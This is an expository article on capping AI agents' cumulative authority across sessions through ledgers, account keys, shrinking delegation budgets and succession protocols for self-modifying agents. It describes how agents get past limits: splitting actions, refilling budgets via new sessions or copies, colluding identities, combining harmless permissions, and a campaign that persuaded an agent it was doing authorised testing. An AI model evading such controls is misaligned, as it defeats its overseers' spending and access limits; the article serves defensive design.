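# Limiting the cumulative authority of AI agents across sessions

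## Sessions, authority and limits

A limit on an AI agent's cumulative authority caps what the agent may do to the outside world in total, across all its runs. The more usual practice is to limit each run separately. For example, an agent that orders office supplies might be allowed to spend 100 dollars each time someone starts it. A cumulative limit would cap what it may spend in a month, however many times it runs.

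An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model, usually a large language model, to carry out a task in steps that nobody has specified in advance. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes agents as systems that can plan, reason and use tools to accomplish real-world tasks. The model itself only produces text, so it needs tools to act. When its text contains a request for a tool, such as a web search or a payment service, the surrounding software executes the request and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or something stops it.

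A limit belongs in that surrounding software, which can refuse a request before it takes effect. Telling the model in its instructions to spend no more than 100 dollars doesn't enforce that limit. The AI company Anthropic makes the same distinction in the documentation of Claude Code, its agent for programmers. The program enforces the permission rules, while instructions to the model affect what it attempts but not what the program allows.

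### What a session is, and what outlasts it

A session is one run of an agent. It has its own working context, which consists of the model's instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its tool calls, and it ends when the software discards that context. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, which documents a service for running agents on hosted infrastructure, describes an agent as a lasting configuration of model, instructions and tools that a customer creates once, and a session as a running instance of that agent working on a specific task. One agent can therefore have any number of sessions, including recurring ones that start on a schedule.

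Companies use "session" more loosely than this, which affects when a count restarts. AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* describes an Amazon cloud service that gives each session its own small virtual machine. By default, the service shuts the machine down after 15 minutes without activity, or after 8 hours regardless of activity, erasing whatever the agent held in memory or on disk. The session's identifier stays valid, and the next request under it gets a fresh machine, so one session in Amazon's sense can be several in the stricter sense. A counter tied to the identifier would keep its total through these shutdowns, unlike one kept in the machine's memory.

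*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an "episodic contract" in which an agent receives a task, works on it, returns an answer or performs an action, and resets. This is convenient for designers because, if the reset were complete, they could assess safety one run at a time, and a clean prompt with authorised tool calls would be enough. But stored memories, lists of unfinished tasks, permissions, login credentials and the triggers that will start the agent again can carry over. The agent's effects on the world, such as a payment, a message or a deleted file, also persist. Ding and colleagues treat these effects as a separate category because the agent does not own them once they have happened, and often nobody can literally undo them.

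Product documentation shows that some data and permissions outlast a session. According to Anthropic's *Session operations*, deleting a session on the company's hosted service removes the session's record, its events, the isolated environment in which it ran and the files it produced there. The agent remains, as do the customer's memory stores, credential vaults and uploaded files. In Claude Code, when a user approves a shell command and chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", the program saves a rule that applies to future sessions in the same code repository, but an approval to modify files lapses when the session ends.

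The next session thus begins with an empty context in a world that earlier sessions have changed. Unless something outside the agent supplies the history, neither the model nor a fresh counter has any record of those sessions. Researchers have paid more attention to helping agents retrieve what they stored than to governing its use. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, 269 dealt with retrieving stored state and only 72 with authority, meaning what entitles a stored item to influence an action. They present these figures as a rough map of the field, not a census. But they deliberately searched for work on governance, so the shortage is probably not just a result of where they looked.

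### Authority and who holds it

An agent's authority is everything it is able and permitted to do to the outside world, including spending, reading, writing, deleting and handing work to other agents. Some writers call this "capability", which in discussions of limits means the power to act, not the model's skill. In this sense, a mediocre model with access to a company's bank account has more capability than a brilliant one that can only answer questions.

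A grant is a decision by a person or organisation to give an agent a stated piece of authority. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, distinguish grants from permissions and approvals. A permission is one specific operation or access that a policy allows. An approval is an explicit confirmation, by the user or a designated reviewer, that lets a sensitive operation through or widens the grant. Zhou and Zhang add that an agent does not have permission to use a tool just because the tool is available to it. Their running example is an assistant that prepares a report from approved records and sends it to one designated recipient. Although the assistant can access the records, it needs separate permissions to pass them to an outside analysis service and to show the draft to a second agent for review.

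In access control, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and "thus the unit of accountability". For the purpose of limits, the principal is the party against whose account an agent's use of authority counts. This may be a person, an organisation, a workflow or the agent itself. With agents, there tend to be several possible principals at once. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on the security of delegation between agents, defines a principal chain that starts with a human and runs through an orchestrating agent to sub-agents, in which each link receives its authority from the one before.

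A ledger is a durable record, outside the agent's control, of authority granted, reserved and used. Both conditions matter. A record that vanishes with the session is only a session counter. A record that the agent can edit, such as its own memory file, offers little protection either, because a mistaken or manipulated agent could wipe out its own past spending. (Ding and colleagues also write of a "task ledger", by which they mean the agent's list of open commitments. That is a different thing.)

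### Quantities, permissions and scope

The word "limit" can refer to at least three kinds of restriction, which are easy to confuse. A limit on quantity caps an amount, such as the number of dollars, calls or deletions. A limit on permissions restricts what the agent may access, and a limit on scope restricts it to a particular task. The office-supplies agent might have 100 dollars, access to a single supplier's website, and the job of restocking printer paper. If it buys a 90-dollar desk lamp from that supplier, it stays within its budget and permissions but goes outside its scope.

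The scope of a permission can also be lost between the user's instruction and the system that enforces it. Zhou and Zhang imagine a user who lets an agent send one particular summary to Alice. The structured policy records this correctly, but the system that issues the credential reduces it to a general permission to send mail. The mail service can then validate the credential correctly and still deliver a message to Bob, because the restriction was lost before this last check.

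*Bounded Agents* keeps quantity apart from the rest in its formal model. Each principal pᵢ in the chain has a scope S(pᵢ), which the infrastructure computes at every hand-over:

S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ R(pᵢ)

Here R(pᵢ) is the scope that belongs to the recipient's role, and ⊓ takes the largest scope that fits inside both, roughly their overlap. A sub-agent can therefore never hold more scope than the agent that called it. "Scope" in this formula is closer to a set of permissions than to the content of a task, though usage in the field is not settled. A budget also sets six ceilings: the depth of delegation, the total possible spread of damage, the number of irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data, the extent to which the agent may combine different domains, and the amount of computing it may use. These ceilings can only fall as work passes down the chain.

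These restrictions are worth separating because what they limit accumulates in different ways. Quantities add up, so ten purchases of $90 come to $900, and a running total tracks them well. It works poorly for permissions and scope. Permissions combine as sets do, so granting the same access twice changes nothing. But access to a customer list from Monday's session and access to outgoing mail from Tuesday's can together allow a leak that neither would allow alone. Scope has no unit, so somebody has to judge whether a series of small tasks has become a job that no one authorised.

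### From session limits to cumulative limits

A session limit is a limit whose count resets to zero in each new session. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes one example, a dollar cap for the company's hosted agents. Designers like such limits because they are easy to implement and deal with the most familiar fault, an agent stuck in a loop that repeats a failing call. The program that runs the session keeps a count, adds to it at every step, and refuses further steps when the count reaches the cap. This takes no shared storage or coordination between machines, and nobody has to work out which earlier runs belong to the same customer.

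A cumulative limit applies to the total over all sessions that count against the same account. Its count has to persist in a ledger after each session ends, whereas a session limit's count is discarded. Without a ledger, the total has no limit, however tight the cap on each session. The word "cumulative" does not always refer to a total across sessions. The budget in *Bounded Agents* includes a ceiling on "cumulative blast radius", but the infrastructure sets that budget at the start of a session, so "cumulative" there refers to the steps within a session.

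Agents can exceed the intended total with or without bad intent. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents on blockchains, describes colluding agents that spread their actions over several identities while each stays within its own rules. It also notes more generally that authorisation tests each transaction separately, so a series of valid payments can break the intended spending limit through repetition, splitting or timing. A misdirected agent can do the same without an adversary, for instance if its task is unfinished and it starts a new session whenever the old one runs out of budget. Ordinary retries can also cause overspending. Zhou and Zhang describe a purchase request that times out although the purchase went through, so the agent tries again and buys a second item. The three cases can look identical in the account's records, which is a reason for counting uses instead of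 trying to infer motives.

Anyone designing a cumulative limit has to decide whose allowance each use counts against, how the system records the use, how much it deducts and when the allowance refills, and who may change the limit. Designers of a session limit can avoid most of these decisions.

A cumulative limit depends on whose actions are counted together. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user authorises the purchase of one item, and the agent passes the job to two buying agents, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits if purchases are counted separately for each buying agent, but the second purchase exceeds the limit if they are counted together for the user's task. The software does not always have the information needed to choose between these methods. On the Amazon service, for example, AWS leaves customers to track which user each session belongs to and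 to cap the number of sessions per user.

If the ledger records a purchase only when the confirmation arrives, a lost confirmation leaves a real purchase unrecorded. If it records the purchase beforehand, a purchase that fails still counts against the budget until someone corrects the entry. Two sessions may also read the same remaining balance at the same moment and both spend it.

A budget can count spending in money, but most other actions have no such unit. Under a limit of twenty deletions a week, deleting a temporary file counts the same as deleting a customer database. How often the budget refills matters just as much, since a useful agent will eventually have to stop if the budget never refills, while an hourly refill makes it little different from a session limit.

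Somebody must be able to change the limit, because budgets turn out too small and circumstances change. In *Bounded Agents*, the agent cannot negotiate its own ceilings, which prevents the most obvious abuse. But a person could still raise the limit each time the agent asks, and the total would then be no better bounded than if the count restarted.

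## Why a limit on each session does not limit the total

Suppose a company lets its purchasing agent spend up to 500 dollars per session and intends it to spend no more than 2,000 dollars a month, perhaps guessing that the agent will run about once a week. The software enforces only the session limit. Four sessions that use their full allowance reach 2,000 dollars, and any spending in a fifth exceeds the intended monthly total. If the company then schedules four sessions a day, the agent runs 120 times in 30 days and can spend 60,000 dollars without anyone raising the session limit or the agent exceeding it.

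Lowering the cap doesn't solve the problem. To keep 120 sessions within 2,000 dollars, the company would have to cut the cap to about 16 dollars, which is too little for many ordinary purchases. The permitted total would still double if someone doubled the number of sessions. The 500-dollar cap does limit the loss from one faulty run. That is useful if somebody examines each session before the next one starts, but much less useful for an agent that runs unattended every six hours.

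### The general argument

The same reasoning applies to any quantity, whether dollars, calls or deletions. A check inside a session can use only the request and the record of what the session has done so far, and that record is empty at the start of every session. Two sessions that make the same requests in the same order therefore get the same verdicts, whatever the rule is. If the check permits one session to use an amount L, it permits N such sessions to use N × L. The agent can exceed any intended total B once N is greater than B/L, which is 4 in the example.

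A more sophisticated check doesn't help, because it still has no information about earlier sessions. Even a human expert who reviewed every purchase, but forgot each session when it ended, would approve the hundredth reasonable order as readily as the first. Refusing half of all sessions at random would halve the expected total, but that total would still grow with N. A check that uses a clock could allow purchases only on Mondays, but any number of sessions can run on a Monday.

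Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, contrasts two policies for the same transfer of credits. One refuses any transfer of more than 10 credits, which the software can determine from the request alone. The other refuses a transfer if the amount, added to what the team has spent in the past 24 hours, exceeds the team's limit. Only this policy needs a record of earlier transfers. In general, if U is the recorded use over all sessions and a is the amount requested, a cumulative limit permits the request only if

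U + a ≤ B.

A designer could instead limit N, the number of sessions. If each session can spend at most 500 dollars, a cap of four sessions a month keeps the monthly total within 2,000 dollars. But if each of the four sessions spent only 20 dollars, the agent would have to stop for the month with 1,920 dollars unspent, whereas a limit on the running total would let it continue. With either method, the system has to store a number between sessions, either the count of sessions or the amount used.

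### Where the apparent exceptions keep their record

Some arrangements limit the total with a ledger that is easy to overlook. The simplest is a prepaid card with 2,000 dollars on it. The agent can use the card in any number of sessions, and the issuer, which stores the balance, declines it once the money is gone. If the company's software instead orders a new 500-dollar card at the start of every session, the issuer still keeps each balance correctly, but the company has only a session limit.

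Software can also copy digital credentials, so an agent can present the same single-use credential twice unless somebody has recorded the first use. *AID-Guard* (2026), a system for authorising the actions of delegated agents, enforces its limit through a durable record that it keeps on its own side, not through anything in the credential. When it issues a credential for one action, it registers the credential and reserves one unit of the agent's quota. When the agent uses the credential, the system changes its status from "issued" to "claimed" in a single step, so a second attempt fails.

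*MAGIQ* (2026), a design for governing agents that communicate with one another, comes closer to a credential with a built-in count. It uses a hash function, which turns one value into another and is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The agent with the message budget starts from a random value and applies the function repeatedly to form a chain, and its user approves the last value. For each message, the agent reveals the preceding value in the chain. The other agent applies the function to this value and checks that the result matches the value it received before. The chain eventually runs out, and nobody can extend it without the user.

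But the other agent has to keep a record of how much of the chain it has received, or it would accept the same value twice. *MAGIQ*'s guarantee holds if at least one of the two agents is honest, so it doesn't cover two agents that agree to ignore the count. The design also ties each chain to one session between one pair of agents. This stops an agent from reusing old values elsewhere, but it means the total across sessions depends on how many chains the user signs.

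A fixed schedule can also limit the total. If a scheduler starts the agent four times a month and nothing else can start it, the scheduler's calendar records every session. But if an employee starts an extra run by hand, or a recovery program restarts a crashed session, the calendar won't include that run. Sessions run by copies or successors of the agent can also go uncounted.

Running only one session at a time gives a weaker bound. If each session takes at least an hour, at most 720 sessions fit into 30 days, so an agent with a limit of 500 dollars per session could still spend 360,000 dollars. Enforcing this bound requires a lock outside the session that prevents a second session from starting while the first is running. When a person starts every session, their memory may serve as the record, since most people would notice that they had launched the purchasing agent ten times in a day.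 Companies lose this informal check when they put the agent on a schedule.

The wording of an instruction can make it harmless to repeat. An agent told to "order ten boxes of paper" buys ten more in every session, but one told to "bring the stock up to ten boxes" buys nothing if the cupboard already holds ten. This doesn't work while an order is in transit, because an agent that starts a new session before the delivery arrives will see too few boxes in the cupboard and order them again.

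### Sessions and agents that run in parallel

Four parallel sessions can spend the whole 2,000 dollars within minutes, while sessions that run one after another give someone time to notice the spending.

Sessions that run at the same time can also exceed the overall limit even when a ledger tracks the total. Suppose the agent has spent 1,500 dollars this month, and each new session checks the total before spending another 500. If five sessions start together, all five see 1,500 and go ahead, bringing the month's total to 4,000 dollars. Peng gives a smaller case in which a team has used 9 of its 10 credits for the day. Two agents each request a transfer of 1 credit from different accounts. Either transfer would be fine alone, but if the software approves both before recording either, the team reaches 11. A database that checks only for conflicting changes to the same account would not catch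 this, because the transfers share only the team's limit. Peng calls this "stale authorization", because the approval relies on a total that has since changed.

The same problem can arise within one task. In Zhou and Zhang's example, the user authorises the purchase of one item in total, but two agents may each buy one. Here L is 1 and N is 2, and the argument holds whether the copies of the limit come from delegation or from new sessions. Both agents hold valid credentials and stay within them, but neither credential can show whether the other agent has already made the only authorised purchase.

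Zhou and Zhang's remedy is a shared record in which a buyer reserves the item before ordering it. Once the first buyer has reserved it, nothing remains for the second. The software must check the remaining quantity and reserve the item in one indivisible step. Otherwise, both buyers could see one item available and reserve it, as in Peng's example.

*Concordat* (2026), a software library for building agents, avoids the duplication by splitting the allowance. When an agent hands over work, the library subtracts the sub-agent's allowance from the parent's budget. A parent that may buy one item can pass this allowance to one buyer and then has nothing to give the other. This works only if the subtraction is done correctly. An early version of the library accepted negative amounts, which let a parent increase its own budget. Splitting also means that an allowance one buyer doesn't need is unavailable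 to the other until someone returns it. And it divides only the budget a parent already has, so it doesn't limit how many parents start with a new budget.

In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated fifty purchasing agents, each of which stayed within its own cap, but which together exceeded their organisation's limit.

### Repeated and split actions

A session limit can fail to prevent a duplicate purchase if the two orders are placed in different sessions. Suppose each session can spend up to 500 dollars. The supplier accepts a 400-dollar order, but the session crashes before the confirmation arrives. The next session starts with a count of zero and an unfinished task, so it orders again. The company has now spent 800 dollars, although neither session exceeded its limit.

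*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) found that agents most often propose an action again after a timeout or a lost confirmation. Ordinary software usually repeats a failed request exactly, so the receiving service may recognise it. An agent may instead make a new plan. Zhou and Zhang point out that it might change the details of the order, split it in two or use a different tool, and the service may then be unable to tell that this is the same purchase.

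An agent can get around a limit on the size of an action by splitting the action into smaller ones. If the company caps each purchase at 500 dollars, an agent can still buy an 1,800-dollar machine by buying its parts in four orders of 450 dollars each. A session cap would block the second order in the same session, because it would bring the total to 900 dollars, but it wouldn't block four orders placed in four separate sessions. An agent may split a purchase without intending to evade the limit, simply because it was refused and looked for another way to complete its task. Mohammadi simulated an attack in which splitting a transfer of 1.5 million dollars got it past controls that capped each order at 50,000 dollars and restricted how often each agent could place one.

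*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes a limit on any single action that a customer-facing agent can take without human approval. It adds a rolling limit on the total because many smaller actions could together do more damage than one. It also recommends monitoring the total across agents that use the same underlying model, since an update to that model could change how they all behave at once.

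US banking rules treat split cash deposits in a similar way. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Under 31 CFR 1010.313, a bank must treat several deposits as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. Two deposits of $6,000 on the same day therefore trigger a report, though the rule doesn't require the bank to refuse them. Deposits of $9,000 on successive days are not added together, but a separate federal law makes it an offence to split deposits to avoid the report.

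Agents can also split a goal that cannot be measured as an amount. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), a paper on AI agents in systems through which organisations share data, considers a planner that divides a forbidden goal into permitted actions for itself and its sub-agents. A system that checks each action separately and stores nothing will permit them all. The paper attributes this weakness to the check needing no token and keeping no persistent state, both of which designers advertise as advantages.

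*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) discusses a documented attack of this kind, a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers persuaded an agent, over many sessions and sub-agents, that it was doing authorised security testing, and it carried out roughly 80 to 90 per cent of the intrusion. Each step looked harmless by itself. The campaign shows that people have already exploited checks that start afresh each time, though it is not evidence about budgets, because the safeguards screened for harmful behaviour and didn't count spending.

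### Permissions that are harmless separately

A running total doesn't catch permissions that are dangerous only in combination, such as access to a customer list and to outgoing mail. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, uses the term "semantic privilege escalation" for this and gives it a formal definition. An agent makes a series of tool calls a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. The policy authorises the effect of each call, but the compound effect

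effect(a₁ ∘ a₂ ∘ … ∘ aₙ)

exceeds the intended scope of the authorisation. The symbol ∘ means that the calls form a sequence, so later calls can build on the results of earlier ones. In ordinary privilege escalation, an attacker typically exploits a flaw in the software to gain a permission that they lack. Semantic escalation needs no flaw and no unauthorised call, which is why a system that checks permissions call by call can't detect it.

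The month of 60,000 dollars fits this definition, with the sum of the purchases as the compound effect and 2,000 dollars as the intended scope. Addition is thus a special case of Chu's definition, and a limit on a sum is easy to enforce because the ledger needs only one number for each account. Limiting other combinations requires a history of the agent's actions and a rule about which actions must not occur together. Order can also matter, since an agent can leak a confidential file in an email only if it reads the file before sending the email.

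*Bounded Agents* enforces rules of this kind within a session. Its infrastructure records the types of action the agent has used and their order, and refuses an action that would complete a forbidden combination. Some rules cover pairs, such as reading confidential data and sending a message outside the company. Others cover longer sequences, such as reading data, writing it somewhere else and then sending it through an internal channel.

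These rules work only if someone has thought of the combination beforehand. In a test with 544 cases of data theft, the system blocked every attack when its list of forbidden pairs was complete, but 39.9 per cent succeeded after one pair was removed. A spending total depends less on foresight, since the ledger can add up purchases that nobody foresaw. Chu's definition has a related difficulty because it depends on the intended scope. The software can't derive that scope from the calls, so a person has to state it in a form that the software can check.

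Chu uses "capability creep" for a more gradual process, in which an agent accumulates permissions or access over successive tool calls beyond what any one task requires. A small initial privilege can grow into full access to a system this way. Chu classifies capability creep as a threat within a single session, and limits cross-session threats to attacks that plant something in the agent's memory and exploit it later. Repeated purchases in fresh sessions fit neither description, since they need no attacker and no memory.

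Capability creep can continue across sessions if permissions carry over. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) found that approvals from harmless tasks can accumulate until agents take actions without the approval they would once have needed. Ding and colleagues observe that agents which reset after every task avoid this drift only because their permissions reset too. But resetting everything between sessions also restores any budget the agent has used up. A designer who wants to limit both spending and permissions therefore needs to keep a running total across sessions while letting permissions expire.

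Letting permissions expire doesn't prevent every harmful combination of actions, because the results of an action can outlast the permission for it. One session may read confidential data and save a summary, and a later session with no access to the original may send the summary out. *Bounded Agents* included a test that split reading and sending between two sessions in this way. The system blocked 23 of 24 attack variants aimed at forbidden outcomes. It allowed this one, as its design implied, because each session has its own history. According to *Bounded Agents*, tracking combinations across sessions would require a durable record of lineage, which connects restarted agents and sub-agents to the grant that gave them their authority.

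## Whose account is charged

A ledger can limit only the total it records under one account. Suppose the company sets up a durable ledger for its purchasing agent, with a limit of 2,000 dollars a month, but the ledger opens a new account for every session. The agent can then spend 60,000 dollars over 30 sessions in a month, even though the ledger records every purchase correctly. To prevent this, the designer has to choose a suitable key, which is the information in each request that determines which account the ledger charges.

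### What opens a fresh balance

The account's key could identify the session, the running instance of the agent, its credential, the task, the user, the organisation or the agent's lineage (its descent from an original grant). One way to compare these keys is by what happens to the balance when someone restarts the agent, copies it or registers it under a new name.

| Key | Restart | Copy | New registration |
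|---|---|---|---|
| Session | Fresh balance | Fresh balance for each copy | Fresh balance |
| Agent instance | Fresh balance if the identifier changes | Fresh balance for each copy | Fresh balance |
| Credential | Same balance | Same balance if the copies share the credential | Fresh balance with a new credential |
| Task | Same balance if the new session keeps the task's identifier | Same balance if the copies keep the identifier | Fresh balance only with a new task |
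| User | Same balance | Same balance | Fresh balance only with a new user account |
| Organisation | Same balance | Same balance | Fresh balance only with a new organisation account |
| Lineage | Same balance | A share of the same balance | Fresh balance if the ledger accepts the agent as unrelated |

Session and instance identifiers are the weakest basis for a cumulative limit, because software creates new ones constantly and easily. A credential usually survives a restart, and some commercial gateways keep a separate count for each one. But companies regularly replace credentials to guard against theft, and each replacement restores the full budget unless the ledger links the new credential to the old one.

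A task often matches what the user meant to authorise. When the user in Zhou and Zhang approves the purchase of one item, a count for the task covers both buying agents. But tasks have no natural boundaries. Restocking the paper this week and again next week could be one task or two, and whoever decides this also decides whether the agent gets a new budget. If the agent can open tasks itself, it can give itself new budgets.

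Limits on user and organisation accounts are harder to evade, because getting a fresh balance requires another person or company, or a convincing fake one. But if all of a company's agents share one account, a faulty research agent can use up the money that the purchasing agent needs for the rest of the month. Giving each user a separate account avoids some of this, but if ten employees can each start the purchasing agent, it gets ten balances.

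A designer can combine keys by charging the same purchase to several accounts. The ledger then permits a request for an amount a only if

Uₖ + a ≤ Bₖ for every account k that the request draws on,

where Uₖ is the recorded use of that account and Bₖ is its limit. For example, the purchasing agent might have 2,000 dollars a month within a limit of 10,000 for the whole company. The smaller account protects the other agents' money, and the larger one still holds if somebody registers the purchasing agent again.

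Counting by lineage makes an agent's restarts and copies share one budget, separate from those of unrelated agents. But it depends on a complete record of descent, because a copy recorded as an unrelated agent gets a new budget.

### Budgets that shrink down a chain

In *Bounded Agents*, the delegation budget follows the chain from parent agent to sub-agent within a session. Its six ceilings cannot rise from one agent to the next. That alone would not be enough, because a sub-agent could start with the same ceiling as its parent and no usage counted against it. Each sub-agent must therefore inherit the amount that the chain above it has already used.

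The ceiling on "blast radius", or the potential spread of damage, shows how this works. The infrastructure gives each resource r a score between 0 and 1. An agent can reach a resource in its scope only if

blast(r) ≤ β_max − β_consumed,

where β_max is the agent's ceiling and β_consumed is the amount already used. Suppose a parent has a ceiling of 0.8 and has used 0.5. Its sub-agent starts with the same 0.5 counted against it, so at most 0.3 remains, and it cannot touch a customer database with a score of 0.4. If its count started at zero, delegation would refill the budget just as a new session does.

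*Bounded Agents* proves that, under these rules, the set of resources within reach never grows from one agent to the next. Its software also gave the expected decision in all 99 test scenarios, which had chains of two to eight steps. But the proof only compares each sub-agent with the agent above it, and doesn't add together what two sub-agents of the same parent use. If each has 0.3 left, they could use 0.6 between them unless the infrastructure also counts their use toward a shared total.

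The larger gap is between sessions, because each one starts with new ceilings and the model does not carry over the amount already used. The threat model also assumes that an attacker cannot work across sessions. That is a reasonable way to isolate the problem of delegation, but it excludes the repeated sessions that a cumulative limit must cover.

An operator could fill this gap by setting each new session's ceilings to whatever remains in an account that persists across sessions. This wouldn't settle which account to charge, and the ledger would have to reserve the amount before another session started.

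### Counting the sessions between two agents

*MAGIQ* limits how many sessions two agents may open with each other, and uses hash chains to limit messages within a session. A central service, the Provider, keeps a register of agents and, for each pair of agents, a counter that persists between sessions. Before one agent can contact another, it must request the other agent's details and a signed authorisation from the Provider. Each request reduces the pair's counter by one, and the Provider refuses further requests when the counter reaches zero.

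Users set budgets through rules. One rule might allow email agents from a particular company to make contact at most 10 times. If several rules match, the most specific applies. When two agents first connect, the Provider looks up each side's budget and starts the counter at the lower one.

The session counter and the message limit together limit the total number of messages. If the Provider permits 10 sessions and the user authorises at most 20 messages in each, the first agent can send the second no more than 200 messages, provided at least one of the two agents is honest. The Provider's check adds little delay, about 3 milliseconds of computation in the tests.

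Counting by pairs leaves other ways to get a fresh balance. A wildcard in a rule can match the email agent of every user at a company. Since each pair has its own counter, 50 such agents could open 500 sessions under a rule with a budget of 10. The receiving agent's user can also set a new budget at any time.

The attacker in *MAGIQ* can clone an agent together with its secret keys. Clones that use the original's identity share its counter, but clones that can pass as separate agents get their own, which allows Sybil-style attacks, in which one party poses as many. The Provider checks that a newly registered agent's name is unique, but a unique name doesn't rule out that the agent is a copy of an existing one.

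For jobs that involve several agents, *MAGIQ* also offers a limit on the whole task. The user sets a total, such as 100 messages, and the coordinating agent divides it into hash chains, one for each recipient. The user signs a Merkle root, a single value computed from the ends of all the chains, which lets each recipient verify that its chain belongs to the approved set. Each recipient can then enforce its part of the limit without knowing what the coordinator has sent to anyone else. With a single shared chain, it would need that history to tell which values the coordinator had already used. The limit covers all sessions within the task, but a new task gets a new total.

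### One balance through copies and new versions

Lineage is harder to track when an agent can change its own software. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) considers agents that replace themselves with new versions, split into several or return to an earlier version. In its first example, an agent that may spend 100 units and run one copy in production creates two modified successors, each requesting no more than the parent had. If a rule checks each successor separately, both receive the parent's full grant, so together they can spend 200 units and run two copies in production at once. The argument about sessions therefore applies to versions too.

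Their solution is a protocol called authorization succession. It treats each version as a "generation" with its own entry in an external ledger. The entry records the generation's software and configuration, the one parent that passed authority to it, and a sequence number that the ledger never reuses. Two generations can therefore have identical code but different entries, and having the code gives neither any authority. A broker outside the agent checks every protected action and permits a new one only if the generation is active, has the necessary permission and has enough budget left.

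Each line of descent starts from a root, which receives a grant from an external authority. Let G be the size of this grant, c the amount that all generations under the root have ever spent, and bᵢ the unspent budget of active generation i. The ledger enforces

c + Σ bᵢ ≤ G.

If the parent has spent 25 of its 100 units, its children can receive 75 between them, perhaps 40 and 35. When a child spends 10, its remaining budget falls by 10 and c rises by 10, so spending never makes room for more. A separate ceiling P limits what the active generations could still spend at any one time:

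Σ bᵢ ≤ P.

Only the lifetime grant G is a cumulative limit. The ceiling on current exposure doesn't count past spending, but it matters when somebody issues a new grant after the old one runs out. With P at 100 and two successive grants of 100, the agents can spend 200 in total. The protocol doesn't cap the number of grants, so total spending depends on whoever issues them.

To replace a generation, the ledger first freezes that generation's remaining budget. It then retires the old generation and activates the new one in a single step, because a crash between two steps could leave both able to spend. The new generation receives no more than the old one had left. Forking works similarly, except that the children together can receive no more than the parent had left. In Zhu and Wang's implementation, no two active children can hold the same permission.

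To support revocation, every generation's entry includes the identifiers of all its ancestors. When someone revokes an ancestor, the ledger adds its identifier to a permanent list, and the broker refuses new actions by any generation descended from it. A descendant that is offline needs no notification, because the broker will refuse its next action. Revocation cannot undo a payment the broker has already approved, and that payment still counts toward the total.

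Rollback restores an earlier version of the software as a new generation. If the current generation has 10 units left, the restored version gets at most 10, even if it had 100 when it last ran. Restarting an agent in a new session does not refill the budget either, because the agent must still act as a generation in the ledger.

These rules can leave some money unusable. After a fork, a child that finishes early cannot return its unused share to its sibling, because the protocol has no operation for merging branches. The children also cannot use any budget that the parent doesn't pass on. Adding money requires a new root, and the ledger accepts one only when no generation in the population is active, so topping up one child means stopping all of them. A company with agents that split often may prefer a shared balance, which avoids unused shares but lets one child spend what another needs.

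Zhu and Wang prove that their protocol conserves authority under ten assumptions. Two are especially demanding in practice. Every protected action must pass through the broker, and every descendant must appear in the ledger under its true parent. If an agent gains access to a payment account that the broker doesn't control, its spending there will not appear in the ledger.

### How Zhu and Wang tested succession

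Zhu and Wang specified that the system should allow 14 of 32 cases and refuse the other 18. Twenty-four of the cases each changed one of six parts of an agent, such as its code, model choice or memory policy. The other eight covered operations and attacks on the whole population, including forks and rollbacks. They ran each case through two interfaces, one using direct calls and the other using messages, and all 64 decisions were correct.

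Zhu and Wang also compared the protocol with simpler rules. A rule that accepts any live session with an unexpired grant allowed all 18 violations. Checking each successor against its parent's limits gave the right answer in 29 of 32 cases, but missed the copying of a budget between siblings. Most of the cases concerned changes to a single successor, where such a rule works well, so the 29 correct answers don't show that it is nearly sufficient. The comparison used simplified rules that Zhu and Wang wrote themselves, not existing products.

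In a separate test, the first generation used 90 tokens of a 100-token budget, and the generation that replaced it could use only the remaining 10. To test recovery, Zhu and Wang stopped the program at 16 points while it was saving a replacement to disk. It recovered the state before the replacement 12 times and the state after it four times. In every case, exactly one generation was left active.

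Another test had two successors compete to replace the same parent. Zhu and Wang tried all 32 combinations of five choices about the order of events, such as which successor made its reservation first. Exactly one successor won each time, and the old generation could no longer act. But the commands ran one after another, so the test did not cover requests arriving at the same moment on different machines.

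Finally, Zhu and Wang connected the ledger to two public systems for self-modifying agents, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine. OurArk produced a descendant through its own procedure. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, they used its editing tool to make one change they had written in advance, and did not run its full self-improvement process. In both cases, the broker accepted an action from the successor and refused one from its predecessor. They then replayed the 32 cases for each system and again got the expected decisions.

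These results are evidence that the software follows the protocol, but not that the protocol would contain agents in real use. The broker ran alongside the two public systems rather than as part of their normal operation. The prototype also relied on a fixed list of who controlled which identity and did not verify who had sent a command. A company would have to add that verification and make sure its staff and software registered every copy. The tests don't show how often the verification or the registration would fail.

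### Several owners and several accounts

In Zhu and Wang's protocol, each generation has at most one parent and belongs to one root. Shared work doesn't always fit this pattern. Suppose an agent arranging a joint delivery for two companies pays 300 dollars for a lorry. The ledger could charge one company, divide the cost or charge each of them the full amount. Charging both in full is safe, but uses up their budgets twice as fast. Dividing the cost requires the companies to agree on shares beforehand. If the agent may choose which company to charge, it can switch to the second when the first company's budget runs out, so its limit is effectively the sum of the two budgets. The protocol doesn't combine grants. When branches work together, their joint action must fall under one existing grant or a new one.

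One owner can also control several accounts that appear unrelated. Zhu and Wang require approval from someone not controlled by the party proposing a new generation, but this depends on accurate information about who controls whom and cannot uncover a secret arrangement between two companies. *MAGIQ* relies on an outside service to verify each user's real-world identity, which makes false accounts harder to create but does not stop two real people from pooling their limits.

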